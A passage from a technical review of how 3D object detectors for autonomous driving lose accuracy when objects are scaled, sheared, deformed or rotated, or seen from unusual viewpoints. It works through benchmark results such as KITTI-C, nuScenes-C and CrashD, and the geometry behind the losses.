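| usual (1.5 m) | 62.5 pixels | 30 m | none |
| 4% taller | 65 pixels | 28.8 m | 1.2 m too near |
| 20% taller | 75 pixels | 25 m | 5 m too near |

Even at the lowest severity, the 1.2 m error leaves a 4 m car with an overlap of only 0.55, which fails the KITTI rule. This fits the KITTI-C results, where the three camera-only detectors' scores fall from 7–11 to 0.1–0.3. Under the nuScenes rule, the 1.2 m error passes two of the four distance thresholds and the 5 m error passes none.

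The errors also grow in proportion to distance, and they are larger for small objects than for large ones. Errors on small objects are also more dangerous, because the detector places the objects farther away than they are. For example, a detector that assumed an adult height of 1.7 m would place a 1.2 m child who is 30 m away at 42.5 m.

Some detectors use this formula as an explicit step. *Geometry Uncertainty Projection Network for Monocular 3D Object Detection* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) shows that in these detectors, an error of 10 cm in the estimated true height can shift an object's estimated position by as much as 4 m. The formula gives a 4 m shift for a car 1.5 m tall at a distance of 60 m.

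Their own detector estimates a spread of possible heights instead of a single value. It converts the spread into an uncertainty about distance and lowers its confidence accordingly. In the example above, a standard deviation of 5 cm in height becomes 1 m in distance, which would multiply the confidence by about 0.37. *GUPNet++* (2023), a follow-up, develops the same idea. The confidence scores then better reflect the likely error in distance, but the method cannot correct the distance when the network misjudges an unusual car's height and predicts a narrow spread.

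### How well the evidence supports this explanation

The explanation follows from the design of detectors that calculate distance from height, but for detectors that learn distance from examples, it is an inference from the pattern of scores.

Scale, shear and rotation all use the same image warping, yet scale is the most damaging of the three for all seven camera-only detectors in KITTI-C and nuScenes-C. FCOS3D, for instance, keeps an mAP of about 17 under both shear and rotation. Warping artefacts alone are therefore unlikely to explain the steep drop under scale. The pattern favours the explanation that scaling misleads the detectors about distance. A direct test would check whether they place enlarged cars too near and shrunken ones too far, but the published scores do not separate these errors.

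Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, tested MonoDepth, a network that estimates a distance for every pixel of an image. They cut out objects, mostly cars, from KITTI photographs and pasted them into other photographs at simulated distances of up to three times the original. When both the size and the vertical position of the car changed, as they would in reality, MonoDepth estimated the distance well. When only the position changed, its estimates were slightly too large and more variable, but still changed with the position. When only the size changed, the estimated distance did not change.

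MonoDepth apparently relied on where the car touches the road. On flat ground,

distance = focal length × camera height / pixels from the horizon down to the contact point

This does not require knowing the car's size. If detectors also worked this way, a taller car standing on the same spot would have little effect on them.

The result covers one depth network and no detector, so it does not refute the size explanation. But it shows a weakness in the scale test, which can cause errors even in a detector that ignores size. Enlarging a 1.5 m tall car by 10% around its centre pushes its wheels 7.5 cm below the road. With a camera 1.5 m above the road, a detector that estimated distance only from where the wheels meet the road would then place a car 30 m away at 28.6 m. Li, Wang and colleagues avoid this problem in their LiDAR data by moving the scaled object back to the ground. For images,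 a cleaner test would keep the wheels in place, as van Dijk and de Croon did.

### German cars and American cars

The scale distortion has a real counterpart in the differences between countries' cars. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, note that the best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup about 5 m long, while in Germany it was a 4 m Volkswagen Golf. The average labelled cars in their datasets differ accordingly:

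| | Width | Height | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (Germany) | 1.62 m | 1.53 m | 3.89 m |
| nuScenes (Boston and Singapore) | 1.96 m | 1.73 m | 4.64 m |
| Waymo (United States) | 2.11 m | 1.79 m | 4.80 m |

The average Waymo car is 30% wider, 17% taller and 23% longer than the average KITTI car. This is a bigger change than the highest severity in Li, Wang and colleagues' test, which alters one dimension by 20%. Part of the gap comes from labelling, since Waymo counts every kind of vehicle as a car. But sales figures also show a size difference, with an average length of 5.15 m in the United States and 4.40 m in Germany.

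Wang and colleagues trained the LiDAR detector PointRCNN on KITTI and tested it on Waymo. It scored 11.9 on fully visible cars within 30 m, compared with 85.3 when trained on Waymo. When trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI, it scored 13.1, compared with 82.5 when trained on KITTI.

The datasets differ in more than car size. They also use different numbers of laser beams, and *GBlobs* (2025) adds that Waymo measures height from the road, while KITTI and nuScenes measure it from the sensor's mounting point, which can bias a detector moved between them. So Wang and colleagues ran two checks to find the cause.

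With the overlap threshold relaxed below about 0.4, detectors trained on other datasets did as well on KITTI as the one trained on it, which means they found the cars but drew poor boxes. Giving each roughly located car its true size, without changing the box's position or heading, raised the score on Waymo from 11.9 to 77.1. A box at the wrong height would still have failed, so the height convention cannot explain much of the drop in accuracy.

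This is strong evidence that size was the main problem for this detector. It doesn't show that size accounts for everything the substitution recovered, because no detector has access to true sizes. On Argoverse, another American dataset, the KITTI-trained detector with true sizes outscored the one trained on Argoverse, 65.7 to 57.8.

LiDAR measures distance accurately, but detectors still depend on familiar sizes because the laser reaches only the sides of a car that face the sensor. The detector has to estimate where the far side is, and Wang and colleagues found that these estimates stay close to the sizes in the training data.

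### Correcting the size bias

Wang and colleagues compared several remedies. The table gives average precision for fully visible cars within 30 m:

| | KITTI to Waymo | Waymo to KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| Add the average size difference to each output box | 16.2 | 3.9 |
| Resize the training cars, then train further | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| Train further on ten labelled local scenes | 70.9 | 67.0 |
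| Train on the local dataset from the start | 85.3 | 82.5 |

Statistical normalization resizes the cars in the training data, which is essentially the scale distortion applied during training. The program adds the difference in average car size between the target and training data to every labelled box, scales the points inside to fit, and trains the detector further on the result. This requires only the average car dimensions in the target region, not recordings from it. Averages from sales data worked slightly less well than averages from the target dataset, but still gave a clear improvement. Between American datasets, whose cars are already similar in size, the method helped less and sometimes made results worse.

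Adding the full difference directly to the output boxes can worsen the results. The detector's boxes already shift a little towards the local sizes, so adding all of it overcorrects.

A recent method avoids this by measuring the error in the detector's own output. *Geometric Refinement and Distributional Alignment for Sim2Real Roadside LiDAR Detection* (2026) applies it to roadside detectors trained on simulated traffic. The method matches confident predictions to labelled objects in real recordings and takes the median ratio of true to predicted size for each class. Without this matching, false detections can inflate the ratio several times over. Real cars were about 5% shorter and 10% narrower than predicted, and real people were about 10% larger. Enlarging the boxes for people by 12% raised average precision for that class from 13.0 to 14.9.

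*CornerPoint3D* (2025) has the detector predict the box's nearest corner, which the laser can measure more directly than the usual target, the centre. Locating the centre requires estimating where the hidden far side is. If a detector assumes a length of 3.9 m for a 4.8 m car directly ahead, it misplaces the centre by 45 cm even when it locates the rear bumper perfectly. Predicting the corner does not recover the car's full length, but the near surfaces matter most for avoiding a collision.

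Size bias remains a practical concern in 2026. *Winning Solution to UrbanTwin Sim2Real LiDAR Challenge 2026 (V2X-Real Track)* (2026) cites Wang and colleagues' finding as a reason to handle truck and pedestrian sizes separately. Trucks are especially hard to correct because they vary so much and appear less often. In the roadside study, real trucks were 49% longer than predicted, but that figure comes from only 33 matched trucks, compared with 2,494 cars.

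## Shear and other changes of shape

Scaling makes a car longer or taller but keeps its sides at right angles. Shear slants the car so its rectangular outline becomes a parallelogram, and free-form deformation bends it irregularly. In the LiDAR benchmark of Li, Wang and colleagues, shear and free-form deformation lower car detection scores more than any other object-level distortion. Much of the drop probably comes from the scoring, because the cars change shape while their labelled boxes apparently stay the same.

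### The shear matrix

A shear moves each point in proportion to its other coordinates. Li, Wang and colleagues use four coefficients:

x′ = x + a·y + b·z
y′ = c·x + y + d·z
z′ = z

The rows of the shear matrix are (1, a, b), (c, 1, d) and (0, 0, 1). The x and y axes lie on the ground and z is height. For a car that faces along the x-axis, a and c slant its outline as seen from above, while b and d make it lean, shifting the roof relative to the wheels. With d = 0.25, the roof of a car 1.5 m tall shifts 37.5 cm to one side.

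The program draws each coefficient at random, with either sign. Its size is between 0 and 0.10 at the lowest severity, and both limits rise by 0.05 at each level, reaching 0.20 and 0.30 at the highest.

The shear in KITTI-C and nuScenes-C uses the same ranges but a different matrix. This matrix keeps one horizontal coordinate fixed and changes the height instead, so one end of a car can rise while the other sinks into the road. The benchmarks' shear tests therefore use somewhat different shapes.

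### Free-form deformation

Free-form deformation, a technique from computer graphics, encloses an object in a grid of control points. Moving a control point drags the nearby part of the object with it. Li, Wang and colleagues use a 5 × 5 × 5 grid and draw the distortion ratio at random from a range that widens from ±0.1 at the lowest severity to ±0.5 at the highest.

In the standard version of the method, the new position of a LiDAR point is a weighted average of all the control points' positions. If s is how far along the grid the point lies, from 0 to 1, the five control points in that direction have the weights

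(1 − s)⁴, 4s(1 − s)³, 6s²(1 − s)², 4s³(1 − s), s⁴

The same formula applies to the other two directions, and the three weights are multiplied together. A point in a corner of the grid moves exactly with the corner control point. For a point in the middle, the central control point has a weight of (6/16)³, or about 5%, and the other 124 control points supply the rest. Moving a single control point therefore makes a soft dent or bulge instead of a spike.

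### What these distortions stand for

Li, Wang and colleagues chose these tests because some real cars have unusual body styles, such as flat sports cars and round vintage cars, and pedestrians change shape when they bend or walk.

The comparison works fairly well for pedestrians, since a person who leans forward looks like a sheared upright person. It works less well for cars, because nearly all cars have matching left and right sides, and the coefficients a and c destroy that symmetry. A sports car is mostly a lower car, which scaling imitates better. Free-form deformation could produce the rounded bonnet of a vintage car, but randomly moved control points will rarely keep the two sides symmetrical. Collision damage is probably the closest match to either distortion among the common causes of an odd car shape.

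### Measured losses

Across eight LiDAR detectors and five severities, shear lowers car AP by an average of 39.71 points and free-form deformation lowers it by 34.93, from an average clean score of about 85. The loss from shear grows from 3.99 points at the lowest severity to 77.67 at the highest, where hardly any correct detections remain. The loss from free-form deformation grows from 2.39 to 67.78.

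The eight detectors lose similar amounts under shear, between 37.27 and 41.37 points, although they represent the point cloud in quite different ways. Their losses vary more under Gaussian noise on the objects' points, from 4.72 to 20.48 points. The similar losses under shear may therefore be due to the test.

Pedestrian scores fall less, by 16.91 points under shear and 11.74 under free-form deformation, though from a clean average of only about 54.

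The other benchmarks include camera and fusion detectors:

| Detector | Input | Benchmark | Clean score | Score under shear | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | LiDAR | KITTI-C | 84.39 | 47.72 | 43% |
| PointPillars | LiDAR | KITTI-C | 78.41 | 39.63 | 49% |
| Focals Conv | both | KITTI-C | 85.88 | 45.77 | 47% |
| PointPillars | LiDAR | nuScenes-C | 27.69 | 26.34 | 5% |
| CenterPoint | LiDAR | nuScenes-C | 59.28 | 49.57 | 16% |
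| BEVFusion | both | nuScenes-C | 68.45 | 60.72 | 11% |
| FCOS3D | camera | nuScenes-C | 23.86 | 17.20 | 28% |
| BEVFormer | camera | nuScenes-C | 41.65 | 24.71 | 41% |
| DETR3D | camera | nuScenes-C | 34.71 | 17.46 | 50% |
| FCOS3D | camera | nuScenes-N | 29.8 | 21.57 | 28% |

Dong and colleagues' results for PointPillars are the most informative, because the same type of detector loses half its score on KITTI-C but almost nothing on nuScenes-C. In Li, Liu and colleagues' nuScenes-N results, shear affects both detectors the least of the four object distortions, though the severities are again random.

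### How much of the loss comes from the scoring rule

Shearing an object around its centre changes its outline but doesn't move the centre. Shear should therefore matter far more under KITTI's rule, which requires an overlap of at least 0.7 for cars, than under the nuScenes rule, which uses the distance between centres.

Take a car 4.0 m long, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m tall, and let all four coefficients have the same size k. Seen from above and ignoring height, the smallest box that encloses the sheared car and keeps its original heading is 4.0 + 1.8k metres long and 1.8 + 4.0k metres wide. This box contains the whole original label, so the overlap is the label's area divided by the box's area:

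overlap = 7.2 / [(4.0 + 1.8k) × (1.8 + 4.0k)]

The lean adds another 1.5k metres to both the length and the width. The next table uses the middle coefficient of each severity and sets the overlaps beside the losses that Li, Wang and colleagues measured:

| Severity | k | Overlap, ignoring height | Overlap with the lean | Average AP points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 3.99 |
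| 2 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 15.49 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 37.54 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 63.85 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 77.67 |

From severity 3 on, a detector that perfectly encloses the sheared car either fails the KITTI rule or passes with no margin for further error, even though the car's centre has not moved.

Real detectors may draw a different box. If a and c have opposite signs, the car's outline keeps its right angles and the shear is nearly a rotation, of 14 degrees at k = 0.25. A box that turns with the car would then overlap the label by 0.75 before accounting for the lean, which still passes. The table therefore describes a plausible case and cannot be used to predict the exact losses.

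The calculation also assumes that the labels were not updated for shear or free-form deformation, since Li, Wang and colleagues mention no such update. Their results fit this assumption. The three distortions with updated labels (scale, rotation and translation) lowered the score by 6.97, 0.52 and 3.77 points, and the other two lowered it by 39.71 and 34.93. But sheared cars also look stranger than slightly turned ones, so the larger drops don't prove that the labels were left unchanged.

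The types of error give more direct evidence. On clean data, 43.81% of the detectors' output boxes are correct, and 9.81% have the right class but overlap the car too little. Under shear, the shares are 29.11% and 24.44%, while the share of boxes that touch no object stays at 46%. The drop in correct boxes is therefore almost entirely matched by a rise in boxes that are on the right car but fit the label badly. The benchmark's term for these boxes is "false detection", which is easy to misread as detecting a car that isn't there.

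However, this group includes any overlap above zero, so the figures do not distinguish a box with an overlap of 0.69 from one with an overlap of 0.05. A near miss also lowers AP in two ways, because it counts as a false positive and leaves the labelled car unmatched. That may be why shear lowers AP by 39.71 points but recall by only 23.00.

Results for pedestrians and cyclists, which need an overlap of only 0.5, a looser threshold than for cars, support the same conclusion. On KITTI-C, PV-RCNN loses 43% of its score on cars, but only 29% on pedestrians and 14% on cyclists.

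The scoring rule cannot explain all of the losses, because CenterPoint loses almost 10 points on nuScenes-C, where overlap plays no part, and the camera-only detectors there lose between 28% and 50% of their scores. For cameras, the likely reason is again distance, because a shear that raises one end of a car and lowers the other changes how tall the car appears in the image. For LiDAR detectors on KITTI, most of the loss probably does come from the mismatch between the box and the label. Scoring the sheared cars again at an overlap of 0.5 would test this.

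### Crashed, vintage and sports cars

*3D-VField* (Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues, 2021) introduced CrashD, a set of simulated LiDAR scenes with damaged and rare cars. The scenes were made in BeamNG's driving simulator, whose physics engine calculates how a car body crumples when another vehicle hits it from the front, rear or side. The simulator then places the damaged car in an empty parking lot, 10 to 40 m from a virtual copy of KITTI's LiDAR, with the dented part in view. It later repairs the car and records it again at the same spot for comparison.

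CrashD has 46,936 cars, half of them damaged. They come from 12 ordinary models and 7 rare ones, which are mostly old cars from Europe, the United States and Asia, plus a wedge-shaped sports car. Every damaged car has an intact twin, so the effect of damage can be separated from that of distance or position. Synthetic shear on KITTI allows the same comparison, but it doesn't model how cars physically deform.

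Lehner and colleagues trained three LiDAR detectors on KITTI and tested them on CrashD without further training. These are the AP scores at KITTI's overlap threshold of 0.7:

| Detector | Ordinary, intact | Ordinary, crashed | Rare, intact | Rare, crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 65.20 | 43.67 | 34.14 | 22.48 |
| SECOND | 72.73 | 56.74 | 41.85 | 32.84 |
| Part-A² | 83.05 | 63.25 | 74.03 | 52.33 |

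Harder crashes lower detection scores more. For ordinary cars hit from the front or rear, PointPillars' score falls from 59.6 to 46.5 after light crashes and from 60.6 to 28.6 after hard ones.

Intact rare cars are harder for PointPillars and SECOND to detect than crashed ordinary ones. Lehner and colleagues suggest that a crash usually changes one region and leaves the rest recognisable, whereas an unusual design changes the whole shape. But for Part-A², the crashed cars are harder. It learns where each point lies within an object, which may help it detect unfamiliar designs whose parts are still in the usual places.

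The counts of detected cars show how much depends on the threshold. For PointPillars, the share of cars found was:

| | Overlap of at least 0.5 | Overlap of at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, intact | 99.0% | 73.5% |
| Ordinary, crashed | 97.7% | 58.1% |
| Rare, intact | 99.5% | 51.6% |
| Rare, crashed | 97.9% | 39.7% |

At 0.5, the detector finds nearly every car, damaged or not, but at 0.7 it appears to miss more than half of the rare crashed ones. The difference between the two columns mostly reflects how precisely the detector locates the edges of the wreck. That precision can matter to a car braking at close range, but misplacing an edge is a much smaller failure than not seeing the wreck. Damage does cause some complete misses, since the number of ordinary cars not found at 0.5 rises from 118 to 266 out of 11,657.

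Much of the remaining error comes from size. When Lehner and colleagues also applied the size correction of Wang and colleagues to the training cars, PointPillars scored 79.42 on ordinary intact cars and 72.59 on their crashed counterparts. The gap fell from 21.5 points to 6.8. If a detector already misjudges a car's size, its box overlaps the true one by little more than the threshold, and a dent can push the overlap below it. Correcting the size leaves enough overlap that the same dent often makes no difference.

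CrashD has limits as a safety test. Its scenes contain only ground, cars and a few broken-off parts, so it cannot test whether a detector would confuse a wreck with a bush or a pile of rubble. No car blocks the view of another, and the data are LiDAR only. The shapes are more believable than sheared ones, but they are still simulated, and the seven rare models cover few of the unusual cars on real roads.

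### Training on deformed cars

3D-VField is a training method that bends the cars in ordinary training data so that the detector learns to recognize a wider range of shapes.

The method places a grid of small arrows, 20 cm apart, inside a car-sized box. This makes 1,656 arrows, and each one indicates how far and in which direction to move nearby LiDAR points. A training program adjusts the arrows to make a detector fail. For every predicted box with a confidence s above 0.1, it calculates

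−overlap × log(1 − s)

and it tries to make the sum as small as possible. A box with an overlap of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9 adds 1.84 to the sum, while the same box at a confidence of 0.1 adds only 0.08. The arrows therefore develop towards shapes that lower the detector's confidence in well-placed boxes.

Without limits, this process produces unrecognisable clouds of points. Lehner and colleagues cap the arrows at 30 cm, blend neighbouring arrows so that surfaces stay smooth, and let points move only along the laser beam that produced them. The last rule keeps the scan physically plausible, because a dented door changes how far a beam travels but not its direction. The method learns separate sets of arrows for 12 viewing directions, then deforms one randomly chosen car in each scene while the detector trains.

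This left PointPillars' score on KITTI unchanged at 77.1. It raised the score on ordinary crashed cars from 43.67 to 52.87, on rare crashed cars from 22.48 to 30.37, and on real American cars in the Waymo data from 40.86 to 44.61. Adding the size correction brought the scores to 87.28 on ordinary crashed cars and 76.42 on rare ones. SECOND and Part-A² also improved, even though the arrows had been learned only against PointPillars.

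On scenes with ordinary intact cars, the number of boxes that matched no car even at an overlap of 0.1 fell from 4,069 to 419, so the gain does not come only from tighter boxes.

Training on stronger deformations did not help more. An older method that moves each point individually made the detector miss 95.9% of the altered cars, compared with 63.4% for 3D-VField, but training on its output lowered the score on ordinary crashed cars to 41.86. Deforming every car in a scene instead of one was even worse, cutting the KITTI score to 59.30, because training then included no normal cars. Random arrows under the same limits gave only a small gain on Waymo and none on the CrashD groups tested. Useful training shapes apparently have to be hard to detect but still look like cars.

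The same idea applies to modified vehicles. Lehner and colleagues describe earlier work by Tu and colleagues, who added objects such as canoes and couches to car roofs in LiDAR scans. Training on these scans helped a detector find cars with roof loads it had not seen before.

*3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions* (2023) includes experiments on semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every LiDAR point instead of drawing boxes. This is a practical advantage when testing on slanted or crumpled cars, because each point keeps its correct label however the car deforms.

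## Rotation and viewing angle

Rotation changes an object's orientation towards the sensor but not its shape. On the road, this can mean a car at an odd heading, a lorry lying on its side, or an ordinary car viewed from an unusual camera position. The driving benchmarks that state their angles test only heading changes of up to 10 degrees.

### Heading, tipping and camera position

Three angles describe an object's orientation. Yaw is a turn about the vertical axis, pitch raises or lowers the front, and roll tips the object to one side. The standard 3D bounding box includes only yaw.

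Moving a camera in a circle around a car gives the same view as turning the car, apart from the lighting and the background. Dong and colleagues therefore intend their rotation to stand for different viewing directions as well. But rotating single objects cannot reproduce the distance errors that raising the camera can cause. Suppose a company moves a detector from a car, with the camera 1.5 m above the road, to a van with the camera at 2.5 m. The view of a car 10 m away tilts by less than 6 degrees, but all wheels appear further below the horizon. A detector that estimates distance from where wheels touch the road, and is still set for a camera height of 1.5 m, would place a car 30 m away at 18 m.

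### Turning a car by up to 10 degrees

A rotation by an angle θ about the vertical axis moves each point of an object as follows:

x′ = x·cos θ − y·sin θ
y′ = x·sin θ + y·cos θ
z′ = z

Li, Wang and colleagues draw θ at random in either direction and turn the labelled box together with the car. KITTI-C and nuScenes-C use the same angles but probably keep the old labels. The overlap column below is for a car 4.0 m long and 1.8 m wide, turned by the middle angle of each range. The last column gives the losses that Li, Wang and colleagues measured with updated labels.

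| Severity | Angle | Overlap of the turned car with its old label | Average AP points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–2° | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 3–4° | 0.92 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 5–6° | 0.89 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 7–8° | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 9–10° | 0.82 | 1.25 |

The mean loss over the five severities is 0.52 points, the smallest for any of the 25 distortions in that benchmark, and pedestrian scores don't fall.

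Even with an old label, the KITTI rule is hardly affected by such a small turn. Seen from above, a car turned by 9.5 degrees shares 6.49 square metres with its original outline, and the two outlines together cover 7.91 square metres. The overlap is therefore 0.82, and the 3D overlap is the same because the height doesn't change. The car would have to turn by about 19 degrees before a perfect box around it fell below the required 0.7. The nuScenes distance rule ignores heading. The nuScenes detection score includes it, but the average turn in the test is only about 0.09 radians, which by itself would lower the score by less than one point out of 100.

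Old labels still do some damage, because real detectors don't draw perfect boxes and a stale label uses up part of their margin. Three detectors appear in both KITTI-based benchmarks:

| Detector | AP points lost, labels turned (Li, Wang and colleagues) | AP points lost on KITTI-C |
|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 0.31 | 4.75 |
| PointRCNN | 0.47 | 5.00 |
| PV-RCNN | 0.60 | 4.46 |

The roughly tenfold difference for the same angles suggests that most of the KITTI-C loss comes from labels that did not turn with the cars, although the detectors may come from different training runs. The KITTI-C figures cover only the middle level of difficulty, while the others average all three, but averaging the KITTI-C losses the same way still gives 3.9 to 5.1 points.

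The small losses also show that Dong and colleagues must have turned the cars roughly in place, because turning them around the sensor would have moved many of them metres from their labels.

### Results by sensor

| Detector | Input | Benchmark | Clean score | Score under rotation | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | LiDAR | KITTI-C | 84.39 | 79.93 | 5% |
| Focals Conv | both | KITTI-C | 85.88 | 77.76 | 9% |
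| ImVoxelNet | camera | KITTI-C | 11.49 | 2.57 | 78% |
| PointPillars | LiDAR | nuScenes-C | 27.69 | 27.80 | none |
| CenterPoint | LiDAR | nuScenes-C | 59.28 | 54.68 | 8% |
| BEVFusion | both | nuScenes-C | 68.45 | 65.13 | 5% |
| BEVFormer | camera | nuScenes-C | 41.65 | 33.97 | 18% |
| DETR3D | camera | nuScenes-C | 34.71 | 27.28 | 21% |
| FCOS3D | camera | nuScenes-C | 23.86 | 17.21 | 28% |
| FCOS3D | camera | nuScenes-N | 29.8 | 13.25 | 56% |
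| PGD | camera | nuScenes-N | 31.7 | 12.46 | 61% |

Camera-only detectors again lose the most. Under rotation, FCOS3D loses twice as large a share of its performance on nuScenes-N as on nuScenes-C, although it loses 28% under shear on both. Li, Liu and colleagues may have used larger angles or happened to draw high severities for rotation, so the nuScenes-N figures can't be matched to any particular angle.

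### Why cameras lose more, and whether the warped image is to blame

Dong and colleagues' general explanation for the weakness of camera-only detectors is that point clouds are noisy to begin with, so a detector trained on them learns to tolerate some disturbance. They also suggest that BEVFormer copes better than DETR3D because it works on a map of the scene from above, where an object's exact shape matters less. For rotation, though, BEVFormer's advantage is small: it loses 18%, while DETR3D loses 21%.

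The geometry that explains the damage from scaling doesn't apply to rotation. If a car seen from behind, with its centre 30 m ahead, turns by 9.5 degrees, its nearest corner comes only 12 cm closer to the camera, so its height in the image barely changes. A detector that calculates distance from height should therefore place it almost correctly. The rotated view isn't unusual either, since ordinary recordings show cars at many headings on bends and at junctions.

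That leaves the image processing as a strong suspect. The program warps the photograph so that the eight projected corners of the box move to their new positions, including the corners that the car itself hides. Suppose the car's nose turns to the right, the focal length is 1,250 pixels, and the roof is level with the camera. These are the positions of the two right-hand roof corners, in pixels to the right of the image centre:

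| Corner | Before | After | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear (visible) | 40 | 25 | 15 to the left |
| Front (hidden) | 35 | 48 | 13 to the right |

The two corners start 5 pixels apart and have to swap sides. A photograph records only the visible surface, so the pixels at the hidden front corner's position show the back of the car. The warp drags them to the right and folds the strip between the two corners over itself. A real photograph of the turned car would show a narrow strip of its side instead. Scaling does not cause this folding, because it pushes both corners outwards.

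The scores partly support this explanation. Both fusion detectors on KITTI-C lose 8.1 points under rotation, while the six LiDAR-only detectors lose between 3.1 and 5.7, so adding the altered image seems to hurt. FCOS3D scores almost the same under rotation (17.21) as under shear (17.20), as would be expected if image damage caused both results. But DETR3D scores 27.28 under rotation and only 17.46 under shear, so image damage cannot be the only cause. A cleaner experiment would replace the warped patch with a rendered 3D model of the same car at the new heading. Without that experiment, the camera results are weak evidence that a slight turn makes a real car hard to detect.

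### Large changes of pose in image recognition

Researchers have tested image classifiers on much larger rotations. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) bought about 100 detailed 3D models and kept the best 30, each from a different class found in traffic, such as a school bus, a fire truck and a traffic light. They rendered the models against a plain background and gave the images to Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. It classified 83% of the objects correctly in ordinary upright views, slightly more than in real photographs, so rendering alone did not make the objects hard to recognise.

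They then placed each object at random positions and rotated it randomly about all three axes. For the median object, Inception-v3 classified only 3.09% of these images correctly. The random positions varied the distance as well as the angle, and the correct answers were concentrated at close range, so some of the errors came from objects that were small in the image. Most of the poses, such as a bus hanging nose-down in the air, will also never occur on a road, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model would fail in driving.

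A second experiment separated the angles. It started from poses that the classifier got right and changed one angle at a time to random new values:

| Angle changed | Share of new poses misclassified | Smallest change found to cause an error |
|---|---|---|
| Yaw | 69% | 10.3° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.0° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.2° |

All the entries are medians. The last column gives the smallest change that caused an error in 100 random attempts, so it doesn't mean that a 10-degree turn usually causes an error. The failure rates are more useful because they show that tipping a vehicle causes errors more often than turning it, as one would expect from training on photographs in which vehicles nearly always stand on their wheels.

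The errors also carried over to YOLOv3, a 2D object detector trained on a different set of photos. Alcorn and colleagues tested it on poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence, and it failed on 75.5% of them. This rate applies to poses already known to be difficult, not to random ones.

Training on unusual poses helped AlexNet mostly with the objects it was trained on. The researchers retrained it on the original ImageNet photographs together with misclassified poses of the 30 models. Its error on random poses of these models fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, but on seven other models from the same classes it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. AlexNet had apparently learned how those particular objects look from all sides, but not how, for example, overturned buses look in general.

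Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, moved the camera instead of the object and searched for the worst views. They first trained a neural radiance field for each of 100 objects. This is a network that learns an object's colour and density at every point in space from a set of images, here 100, and can then render it from new positions. They limited the camera's movements so that people could still recognise the objects. The search looks for a whole distribution of camera positions, p(v), that maximises

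average classification loss + λ × entropy of p(v)

The entropy term measures how widely the positions spread. Without it, the search would tend to settle on a single viewpoint, which a real camera could hardly match exactly and which might depend on rendering flaws.

Random viewpoints misled the classifier ResNet-50 in 54% of cases and the newer ViT-B/16 in 48%. The viewpoints found by the search misled them in 89% and 82%. On images of the original objects rather than the neural copies, the viewpoint at the centre of the distribution found by the search misled ViT-B/16 in 88% of cases with the entropy term and 77% without it. For road safety, the gap between random and worst-case views matters more than the highest failure rate, since viewpoints in traffic are not chosen to make a detector fail. But even the random views came from a much wider range of camera positions than a car normally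 has.

Dong, Ruan and colleagues turned these difficult views into a test set, ImageNet-V, on which 40 classifiers of many kinds did markedly worse. In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), Ruan, Dong and colleagues then trained classifiers on such views and made them significantly more robust.

*OOD-CV* (2021) uses real photographs, which avoids the doubts about realism that renderings raise. It sorts them by what is unusual: the object's shape, 3D pose or texture, the surroundings, or the weather. This lets researchers measure the effect of pose separately from that of, for instance, a strange background. The dataset's successor, *OOD-CV-v2* (2023), adds occlusion. However, collected images cannot reveal a model's worst viewpoint, as *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) points out.

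### Viewpoint in recent vision models

Much larger general-purpose vision models have since replaced these older classifiers in many uses, but their size doesn't guarantee that they represent pose well. According to *PoseBench* (2026), almost none of the usual pretraining methods explicitly teach these models about pose or 3D geometry. The benchmark tests whether they learn it anyway, using seven collections of objects, from toy figures to industrial parts and household objects. It finds that robustness to real images varies substantially between model families.

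A 3D detector has to recognise a lorry whatever its orientation and also report which way the lorry faces. These requirements conflict, because a model that ignored pose completely would do well on ImageNet-V but could not estimate a heading.

*PROGRESSLM* (2026) tests whether models that handle both images and text can judge from a picture how far a task has progressed, given a demonstration. Most did substantially worse when only the camera position was changed, so that the picture and the demonstration came from different viewpoints. The drops were especially large for small and medium-sized models. Step-by-step reasoning gave even GPT-5, which is no longer OpenAI's newest model, only a modest gain across viewpoints. The models were judging progress rather than finding objects, so the result is at most a hint about driving. It shows, however, that newer models can still be sensitive to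 viewpoint, as older classifiers were.

### Overturned and oddly parked vehicles

A low loss at 10 degrees says little about a car parked across the lane and almost nothing about a lorry on its side.

The car across the lane is probably the easier case, because detectors have learned from crossing traffic what a car looks like at 90 degrees. The greater risk may be mispredicting where such a vehicle will go, as with the towed pickup that Waymo cars struck. Extending the rotation test to 90 degrees would be simple for LiDAR, but the labels would need updating, because a car turned that far overlaps its old label by only 0.29. The program would also have to remove points on surfaces the laser could no longer reach and add points on those it now could.

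An overturned lorry presents its roof or underside to approaching traffic, and the results for pitch and roll suggest that recognition is worst from these angles. Overturning also causes a problem for scoring by box overlap. A lorry 12 m long, 2.5 m wide and 4 m high fills an upright box 4 m wide and 2.5 m high when it lies on its side. If a detector finds the lorry but draws a box of its usual proportions on the same spot, the overlap is only 0.45. The KITTI rule for cars would reject that box and count the lorry as missed, as if the detector had drawn no box, even though a driving system could use the box to brake. A test with overturned vehicles should therefore record separately whether the detector reported any obstacle there, whether it named the right class, and how well the box fitted.

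## Motion blur

A camera collects light for a few thousandths of a second per picture, and anything that moves across its view during that time leaves a streak instead of a sharp edge. LiDAR has a related problem because it measures different points at different moments, so the points on a moving object can end up in the wrong places relative to each other. Benchmarks use "motion blur" for both effects and for blur from the recording car's own movement, although only the object's movement clearly counts as object noise.

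### How long the streak is

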